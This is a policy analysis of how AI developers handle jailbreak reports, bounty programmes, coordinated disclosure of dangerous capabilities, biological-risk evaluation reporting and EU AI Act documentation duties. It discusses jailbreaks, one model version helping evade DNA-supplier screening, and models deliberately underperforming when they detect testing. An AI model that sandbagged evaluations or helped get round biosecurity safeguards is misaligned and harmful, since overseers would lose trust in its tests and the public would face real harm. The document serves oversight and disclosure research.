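A software company can usually fix a reported flaw by correcting the faulty code. A jailbreak, however, exploits how a model responds to language, and a developer that trains the model or a separate filter to block one technique may leave a similar one open. Even Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 doesn't stop the reported technique every time. Developers disagree about how much a report can achieve. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Google considers jailbreaks a long-term problem for which disclosure programmes are the wrong solution. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

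The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If one developer fixes it and the researcher then publishes, attackers can try it on the others. Ordinary software has this problem too. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that when certain flaws affected several vendors' products, the median gap between the first patch and the last was 35 days, and the longest was more than a year. A deadline for publishing a jailbreak therefore has to allow for the slowest affected developer, and the researcher may not know who that is.

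When a model runs on the developer's servers, deployers have to wait for the developer to repair it, but the fix protects every customer at once, so disclosure doesn't need Project Zero's extra 30 days. With a model that anyone can download, the developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have.

Keeping jailbreaks secret is also unsafe, because attackers look for them on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks.

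### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, have both reported jailbreaks to developers. Their essay describes what an outsider could do in August 2026.

| Developer | Way to report | Conditions or response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks |
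| OpenAI, for the same weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; researchers agree a publication date with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action and no place to describe the method |
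| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | Only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak in October 2025 |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. A researcher who finds a way to make a model help with a chemical weapon may therefore have to either promise permanent silence or send an email that nobody answers. Testing for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so the researcher may also risk a ban or a lawsuit by reporting the jailbreak.

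Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) addressed that risk in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written with specialists in software security, law and policy. They propose safe harbours for outside testers who follow agreed rules. Researchers would file standard reports, making flaws easier for developers to reproduce and rank. Developers would accept reports on many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and a shared system would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI flaw reports to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

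The confidentiality agreements have a reasonable purpose, since a working jailbreak can do harm if it leaks before it is fixed. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreements have no end date and prevent researchers from warning governments. It is also unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

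The essay attributes the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the open one for hacking followed the government's order against Fable 5. That may be right, but safety is also a reason to treat the two subjects differently. Defenders who learn what a hacking jailbreak exposed can repair their software, whereas a recipe for a weapon remains dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. This justifies keeping the recipe and perhaps the full prompt secret, but not how many serious jailbreaks researchers found or how long the fixes took.

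Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its safeguards held up has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Gleave says that even though FAR.AI tests models for several developers and knows their staff, they still dispute its ratings and decide alone when to act. Fear of lawsuits may make some developers reluctant to acknowledge a report in writing, and a jailbreak report to a developer has no protection comparable to CIRCIA's.

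Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose reforms in two tiers. The ones that developers could make immediately are:

- Let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and let them tell governments and other affected developers sooner.
- Publish the grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year on many kinds of harm, instead of running short competitions on narrow topics.
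- Share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers routinely.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would check the researchers' identities, grade each report on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period, it would pay the researcher a reward, help them publish, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how quickly each company fixes them. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988.

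A clearinghouse would remove the conflict of interest in grading, but it would also hold working attacks on every major model, which would make it an attractive target. Under the proposal, AI companies would pay for the rewards, and if they also paid for the staff, researchers might doubt its independence. The first-tier reforms have neither problem. Anthropic's hacking programme has already adopted several of them, so other developers would find it hard to argue that they are impractical.

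### Warning rival developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already share information about risks privately under an agreement the Forum arranged. Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what they share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as signs of an attempt to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

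A member could use a jailbreak report to embarrass a competitor, but it knows the competitor will eventually receive a similar report about the member's own model. This shared risk probably does more than any contract to keep members discreet.

The forum takes no part in compulsory incident reporting, and the slides advise designing information-sharing so that it doesn't accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. If every private warning to a rival had to go to a regulator too, companies might send fewer of them. But without such a duty, a regulator could remain unaware of a flaw that all the leading companies know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would reveal no flaws but would let outsiders judge whether the channel works.

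### Warning defenders about a new capability

Some dangerous findings concern a model's capabilities rather than its flaws. If a model becomes very good at finding security holes, its developer can restrict who uses it, but only other companies can repair the holes. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to warn those companies. A "dual-use" capability here is one that could seriously threaten public safety but might also help with defence.

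Developers, government testers or independent researchers would report such a capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular danger, which could bring in companies. In one of the paper's examples, tests before release show that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and developers use that skill to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, an improved biological design tool makes it easier to design pathogens, and agencies track its progress while preparing countermeasures. The public would hear later, once defenders had been given as much time as possible.

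The plan depends on people agreeing about what to report, but many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for silence might then report everything. The paper points to the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. Companies unsure whether the law protects a particular report might instead hold it back. The plan also built on a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, after the paper appeared.

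In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start without a government coordinator. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give access to large technology and security companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, as well as JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

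Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic's staff had used the model to find these two before the partners began work, and the volunteers who maintain the programs had fixed both. But over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic kept their details secret.

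Early access therefore helps only as fast as people can repair the flaws the model finds. Companies like Apple and Microsoft have large security teams, but a volunteer project may have two or three people to check hundreds of reports, so Anthropic was sensible to offer open-source organisations money as well as access. A hospital outside the programme could still benefit by receiving the repaired software, without seeing the model or the list of flaws. But it had little time, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, whereas Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to fix a single flaw.

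## What labs publish and withhold from biological risk tests

A leaked recipe for a biological weapon has no quick fix, since even a new vaccine takes months at best. AI developers still publish a good deal about their biological tests, including results that sound alarming. People mostly disagree about whether developers should also publish their methods and detailed results.

### How a biological test works

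Exams are the cheapest kind of test to run. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score leaves out questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than how much of that knowledge an ordinary user could get.

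Exams don't show whether a model can complete long tasks, so testers also give it work with many steps, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge the quality of its answers. Developers often give these specialists a version with some safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak.

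An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose 40 people without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Twenty can use the model and the internet, and twenty can use only the internet. If 12 succeed with the model and 5 without it, the uplift is 60% − 25% = 35 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 64 points, so the model might help slightly or a great deal. Trained virologists might show no uplift, because most would succeed without the model. A reader who doesn't know how many people took part, or what they already knew, can't interpret the result.

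Those facts and the score are useless to an attacker. The questions and answers could help one if they contain practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. The full threat model could also help, because it describes step by step how an attack might work. Testers use extra software or additional training to get the best performance out of a model, and an attacker could copy these methods. Detailed results might show which steps the model does well and which an attacker would have to do without its help.

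### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published proposed rules for what to report. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* came out of discussions among the forum's member companies and outside specialists. Besides information hazards, the forum worries about "attention hazards", meaning that a report might alert someone to a way of misusing AI that they had not considered. It therefore defaults to caution and would share information with a wider group only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create either hazard.

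| Who may see it | What the tier contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Research question, field of biology, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations; full methods and results for tests that are already public | Outsiders can judge and compare the results, and the hazard is small |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, ways of enhancing the model\* | Specialists can repeat or criticise the work, but the same detail could guide an attacker |
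| The developer, and others who need the information to act, such as security agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private question sets | Attackers could exploit a weakness directly; the data may be hazardous or commercially valuable |

A public report on an exam, for instance, should include one sample question with any dangerous detail, such as the name of the virus, removed. It should also give the general level of risk before and after the developer added safeguards. For the most destructive threats, the forum would keep the full threat model mostly private, even from trusted experts.

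The forum suggests that a developer may share a weakness more widely once it is fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months. That is much longer than the 90 days Google Project Zero allows for fixing a software flaw. A year may be reasonable if the developer has withdrawn the model by then, but people who downloaded an open model could still be running the version with the weakness.

In the forum's list, 8 of the 18 items have an asterisk, which means their tier depends on the result. If a test shows that a model can't do a certain task, the developer can publish the model's name, a sample task and the score without much worry. But if the test shows that the model does the task very well, and that one line of questioning gets past its safeguards, an attacker could learn from the same three facts which model to use and what to try. The forum would then hold back the finding until the developer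 has fixed the problem.

The forum's advice is less clear for a model already on sale. In one place it favours naming the model, because outside security experts can then help fix it, but elsewhere it advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A system card describes a named model, so its author can't hide the name and has to decide when to publish the finding.

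### Claims that a model can't do something

Some of the forum's experts want developers to disclose more about their tests when they say a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they say it has one. If the model does lack the capability, the details of the tests are less hazardous, because the model couldn't help anyone do what they describe. A claim that a model lacks a capability also needs more checking, because a developer may rely on it to release the model with fewer safeguards, and the model may have failed only because the testers didn't try hard enough. When a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the forum says researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

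This is mostly sensible, though a test that is harmless to publish this year may become harmful later. Developers reuse questions, and the next model may be able to answer them. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers will score well regardless of its real ability.

Developers have been willing to publish findings that their models could be dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk, the first of its products to get that rating. According to Fortune (2025), the rating means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". A citizen can understand both statements, and neither contains instructions an attacker could follow. But once a developer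 admits that a model is dangerous without safeguards, safety depends on whether the safeguards work. The forum does not ask for the same extra openness about claims that they do, which seems a mistake.

The forum's experts disagreed most visibly about whether testers should publish the ways they enhanced a model. Many wanted them to, but too few agreed to put this information in the public tier. Critics of a reassuring result need to know whether the testers spent an afternoon on the model or three months, and whether they gave it any tools, but attackers would like to know exactly which tools worked. As a compromise, the forum suggests that a developer could publish the hours of effort and the general approach, and keep the detailed methods within trusted networks. Publishing the hours has almost no downside, and no developer has a good safety reason to leave them out.

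### Two models from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, quotes much of Anthropic's biology section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He describes an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer tests. The table also includes what SecureBio published separately, since a reader would need both documents to judge the model.

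| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Teams used the model on two scenarios, and graders scored their reports | Tests of whether the model can predict the results of experiments, invent computational methods and run a simulated laboratory; exams and red-teaming by SecureBio |
| Scores | No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | About 61% on SecureBio's virology exam |
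| Comparison with people | Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model | Expert baseline of 21.6% on the same exam |
| Threshold | Below CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons | High |
| Outside testers | Britain's AI Security Institute, in the part of the card on alignment | SecureBio; Sequitur Research, for the simulated laboratory |
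| Not published | What score would have put the model over CB-2 | The 21 experimental results behind one of the tests, when OpenAI used them |

Anthropic's human comparison is weaker than it looks. Graders estimated how long the work would have taken, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have done it in 16 hours without the model. People who have just used a tool may misjudge how they would have done without it. Still, the estimate was 8.4 working days for the earlier Opus 5.5, so the direction is worth knowing even if the exact number isn't reliable.

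Anthropic also published more interpretation than the forum's scheme might lead one to expect. The card describes poor judgement in the model's scientific work, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and exaggerating how new an idea was. These criticisms help explain why Anthropic considers the model less dangerous than its scores might suggest, and they are too general to help an attacker much.

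OpenAI kept its 21 experimental results private for a different reason. The model had to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support, and it might have memorized the answers if they had been on the internet. Seven academics therefore supplied results they had not yet published. This secrecy protects the test, so it can end once OpenAI retires the test.

Developers can publish more about a test when it uses harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulation, so a description of the test reveals much less than a real weapons protocol would. But experts then have to judge how well success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one. They may disagree, and a reader who can't see the full threat model has little basis for judging who is right.

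Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about a dozen pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It covers threat models, independent testing, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. A reassuring score means little if the model did so, because a model that hides an ability gets the same result as one that lacks it.

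The three companies use different thresholds, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High level and for Critical, the level above it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon. A reader can't compare a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 with a High rating. Exams that an outsider gives to every model are more useful for comparison. On SecureBio's virology exam, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same.

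### A weakness that moved through the tiers

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 shows how private and public disclosure can follow one another. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, one version of the model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests under the same conditions.

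OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio told the public about the weakness on December 2. By then the finding was little use to attackers. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone had got past the filters or had special permission to work without them.

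The public learned that OpenAI's first attempt had been worse than its predecessors, a fact a company might prefer to leave out. SecureBio says it kept control of its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI still decided whether and when SecureBio got access. An evaluator that needs an invitation to test the next model has some reason to soften its criticism. SecureBio's willingness to publish is reassuring mainly because the finding was specific and unflattering.

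Outsiders can also check a developer's conclusion without special access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that this earlier model was below CB-2. The reviewers noted that the decision depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. The latest automated CB-2 test they knew of appeared in a May 2026 system card. Automated tests are easier for others to repeat. Few outsiders could afford expert teams of their own, so most have to rely on the developer's account of who took part and how the grading worked.

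### How open the companies are overall

These cards come from companies that publish a relatively large amount. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what seven developers had published about dangerous capabilities. It rated the detail on biological and chemical tests as high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and moderate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no such tests reported for DeepSeek R1. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that when publication was voluntary, developers reported anywhere from more than ten tests to none.

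Google's moderate rating came after a delay. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, which critics said broke promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Information hazards can't explain the missing card, since Google could have left out the dangerous passages and published the rest. American and European laws have since made some safety documents compulsory.

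*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies' promises rather than their test results. It scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, most of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

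The low scores partly reflect strict criteria, based on a risk management framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. The study marked only what the companies' frameworks promised, so a company could test its models carefully and still score badly. But one finding bears directly on the system cards. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.

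Mowshowitz has the same complaint about Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model should stay below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind. By the forum's logic, a developer should be most open here, because "below CB-2" is a claim that the model can't do something. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would have triggered stronger safeguards.

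Anthropic may not have a secret cut-off score. Mowshowitz thinks that it collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement, and a single cut-off on an imperfect test could easily give the wrong answer. Even so, Anthropic could describe in advance the kinds of result that would count for and against crossing the threshold. Otherwise it can shift the threshold slightly with each model without anyone outside the company noticing.

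Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. A published list of changes makes this easier to spot. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has such a list, which includes changes to the scope of redactions and a new version of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### Who could use the details

A government evaluator such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute can make good use of nearly everything in the forum's first two tiers. Its staff can repeat a test, try other ways of drawing out the model's abilities, and tell the developer if a reassuring result was due to weak testing. For this work, they need the full methods more than the headline result, which is public. An earlier Anthropic system card lists red-teaming with CAISI among its biological tests.

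Rival developers mainly need the threat models and methods, so they can look for the same danger in their own models. Techniques for enhancing a model are harder to share with rivals, because a technique that improves its results on a biology test may also improve its work for paying customers.

Biosecurity researchers can strengthen the defences outside the model, which neither governments nor AI companies do well. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on its test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks. The public can't do much with that figure. The suppliers and the people who write their screening software could improve the checks, but they would need to know which methods worked. The forum doesn't mention them among its examples of trusted recipients, unless they count as "key vendors", but they should probably be near the top of the list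 for this finding.

Developers already vet biologists for access to some models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for the less restricted Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-science model, has a section on "trust-based access" and publicly names eight biological and chemical tests. A laboratory trusted to use a model could arguably also be trusted with more detail about how the developer tested it. But a developer can monitor a laboratory's use of the model and end its access, while it can't recall a document that someone has copied. That is a reason to share test methods with fewer people than can use the model, but not to withhold them from everyone.

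The public needs only the general findings, and so does a hospital that uses GPT-6.2 to write letters. However, including one harmless sample question makes the tests more credible.

### Sharing between national institutes

Most countries have no large AI developer, so their governments depend on what the American and British AI safety institutes tell them. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) works out what those two should share with the international network of AI safety institutes. Thurnherr considers whether the information is a company's property, and whether a leak could help others build more capable AI or threaten national security.

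If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share by default. That covers testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and software such as Inspect, the British institute's platform for running tests. At the other extreme, Thurnherr would keep model weights, access to unreleased models and pre-release test results out of the network, though the two institutes might share some of this with a single trusted ally.

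Detailed test methods fall into a "gray area" between the two. Sharing the tasks and the techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities could let more countries run their own tests, but if the methods leaked, they could help someone draw out the same abilities and use them. Thurnherr leaves the decision to be made case by case, and suggests that future work split the broad categories into smaller ones. For biological tests, one split seems fairly obvious. An institute could send its partners the scoring software, the trial design and a harmless version of the task, and withhold the hazardous questions and the most effective techniques.

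Too much sharing also has a drawback unrelated to leaks. If every institute copies the British tests, they will all miss whatever those tests miss.

In this scheme, results from before a model's release move into the gray area once the model is out, because sharing them then does less commercial harm. Waiting protects the institutes' relationship with the companies, which may be under no obligation to cooperate and could stop handing over information. But it means that the other countries hear about a biological risk only when their own citizens, and anyone planning an attack, can already use the model. The institutes could at least tell those countries the general level of risk a few days before release, so that they don't first read about it in a system card.

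### Does "hazard" hide embarrassment?

The companies that a bad result would embarrass are members of the forum that drew up the tiers. The forum calls its advice general, not absolute, and the asterisks give a developer plenty of room to move an awkward finding out of the public tier.

However, some of the people who might read a detailed protocol have the training and motive to use it. According to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological work. This evidence also comes from a developer, and it doesn't show that anyone learned anything from a published test.

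Thurnherr, who works at King's College London and not for a developer, is also wary of circulating detailed methods. The forum's public tier includes much that a company might want to hide, such as the main findings, the study's limitations and the level of risk before safeguards. A developer that followed the scheme honestly would have to publish any bad news, if only in general terms.

The forum's argument for withholding information is weaker where it mixes safety with business. It gives proprietary concerns as one reason for keeping training data private, and detailed methods can also stay private because a company owns the test. These commercial interests may be legitimate, but they don't make the information hazardous. Developers could label each omission to show whether the information is hazardous, commercially sensitive or withheld to keep the test valid. An attacker would learn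 very little from the label, and an outside reviewer would have a specific claim to check.

Readers can judge some omissions without such a reviewer. If a card leaves out the number of participants, the hours testers spent on the model or the kind of result that would have crossed a threshold, the developer can't plausibly claim that publishing this information would have risked helping a terrorist.

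## What European law sends to the regulator, downstream companies and the public

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires AI developers to prepare one set of documents for regulators and another for companies that build on their models, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A voluntary code of practice adds safety reports and deadlines for reporting incidents.

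These rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The rules have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU amended the act in 2026, mostly to delay or simplify other duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of the law as of July 27, shows no change to the main article on these documents.

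### Three sets of documents

The act's Annex XI lists the documentation a developer must have ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation describes the model's tasks, design, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. The developer hands it over only if a regulator asks.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must prepare a longer file. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a level the leading companies' models passed some time ago. *Annex XI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these developers to add how they evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

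The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers downstream providers, the law's term for companies that want to build a product on the model. They should receive enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties. But the minimum set by the annex consists mostly of technical facts, such as the format of inputs and outputs, the licence and the software the model needs. It doesn't include test results or known faults.

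The public gets the summary of training content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission's template for this summary helps to enforce copyright and data protection law. An early draft called for developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they had collected data from, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. A newspaper could use such a list to find out whether a developer had copied its articles. A parent wondering whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager would learn almost nothing from the summary, yet it is the only document about a model that Article 53 requires a developer to publish. Developers whose models were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to produce one.

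Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the files for regulators or builders, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that builds on a smaller open model can examine the model, but Article 53 gives it no right to ask the developer how the model fails.

### Who receives each item on the form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines these lists into a single *Model Documentation Form*, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the law.

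| Subject | Builders receive | Only regulators can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name, versions, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Proof that a copy of the model is genuine |
| Design | General architecture, types of input and output and their maximum size, the model's size as a range | Main design choices and the reasons for them; the model's exact size |
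| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of product, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Distribution | The kinds of access and licence open to builders, any code or data supplied with the model | Every route by which the model reaches EU customers, and how much access each gives |
| Training data | Type, broad origin, how the developer cleaned it | How the developer obtained it, its amount, its subjects, regions and languages, checks for illegal content and bias |
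| Training and energy | Nothing | Training methods and the reasons for them, duration, computing power, energy use |

Regulators can also ask for nearly everything in the middle column, apart from practical details such as the hardware a builder needs.

Some readers get more precise answers than others, mainly because of commercial secrecy. A rival could learn a good deal from exact figures, and it might itself be a customer. If a model has 73 billion parameters, or weights, the AI Office can get that figure, but national authorities and downstream companies see only "50B–100B". For computing power, the AI Office gets two significant figures and a national authority gets the order of magnitude. The European drug database also shows each group a different share of the facts, but it does so to protect patients.

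Builders are supposed to get their part without asking. A regulator has to request its part, state the legal basis and purpose, and limit the request to what it strictly needs. A national authority must go through the AI Office. Requiring a request seems reasonable for an ordinary model, because automatic reporting would send the AI Office thousands of files that nobody reads. But requests would be a slow way to find out about a flaw like the one in Fable 5, and the form has no space for flaws, test results, safeguards or incidents. For models with systemic risk, the code deals with most of these in a separate chapter on safety and security.

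### Reports on the most powerful models

A developer that has signed this chapter must give the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report covers how the model behaves, which risks the developer examined, what the tests found, which safeguards the developer added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer may redact only what national security law requires.

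A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report that at least explains why it decided to go ahead with the release. Millions of people might then be using the model for three weeks before the regulator has read the complete evidence.

The public gets a summarised version that describes the test results and safeguards in general terms. Developers can remove passages that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They have to publish the summary only if, and as far as, publication is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and under this wording they could argue that it isn't necessary.

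Still, this arrangement lets officials check redactions by comparing the full report with the public summary. That works only if they have the staff to make the comparison and test the claims. In November 2026 several civil society organisations and two members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. In their letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and the computing power companies say they used.

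Article 55 of the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets specific deadlines, counted in days from when the developer learns that its model was involved. As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

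| What the incident caused | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should explain the chain of events, the root cause and the developer's response, and include any pattern that seems connected, such as earlier near misses.

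The Commission states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, so a developer can send a first report before it knows who was at fault. CIRCIA, the American law on cyberattack reports, will give companies more protection than this. European regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, but a developer's lawyers may still prefer a vague first report.

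These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Unlike CIRCIA, Article 55 doesn't oblige the agency that receives a report to warn others who could use the information. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Companies that build on the model don't receive the reports.

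### What a medical advice service would receive

Suppose a small firm in Lisbon builds a service that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to rest at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The service runs on a large commercial model whose developer has signed every chapter of the code. The firm worries most that the service might tell someone having a heart attack to rest.

| What the firm needs | What it would do with it | What the rules give it |
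|---|---|---|
| Intended and prohibited uses | Check that the developer allows medical advice | Yes, without asking |
| Known failures, such as missed heart attacks | Send everyone with chest pain to a doctor | Partly: a general right to understand the model's limitations, but no item on the form |
| Languages and medical content in the training data | Decide whether to test more in Portuguese | No, although regulators can ask for it |
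| Safeguard settings | Find out which medical questions the model will refuse | Partly: the use policy, but nothing about the filters |
| Notice of changes to the model | Repeat its tests before patients use the new version | Partly: updated documents, but no advance notice |
| Notice of incidents | Warn users or switch off a function | No |

If the firm asks for more than the form contains, the code says the developer must supply what the firm needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its product and to comply with the act. The developer has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances, and may still protect its trade secrets. Article 53 of the act sets no deadline, so a firm whose developer hasn't signed the code could wait longer.

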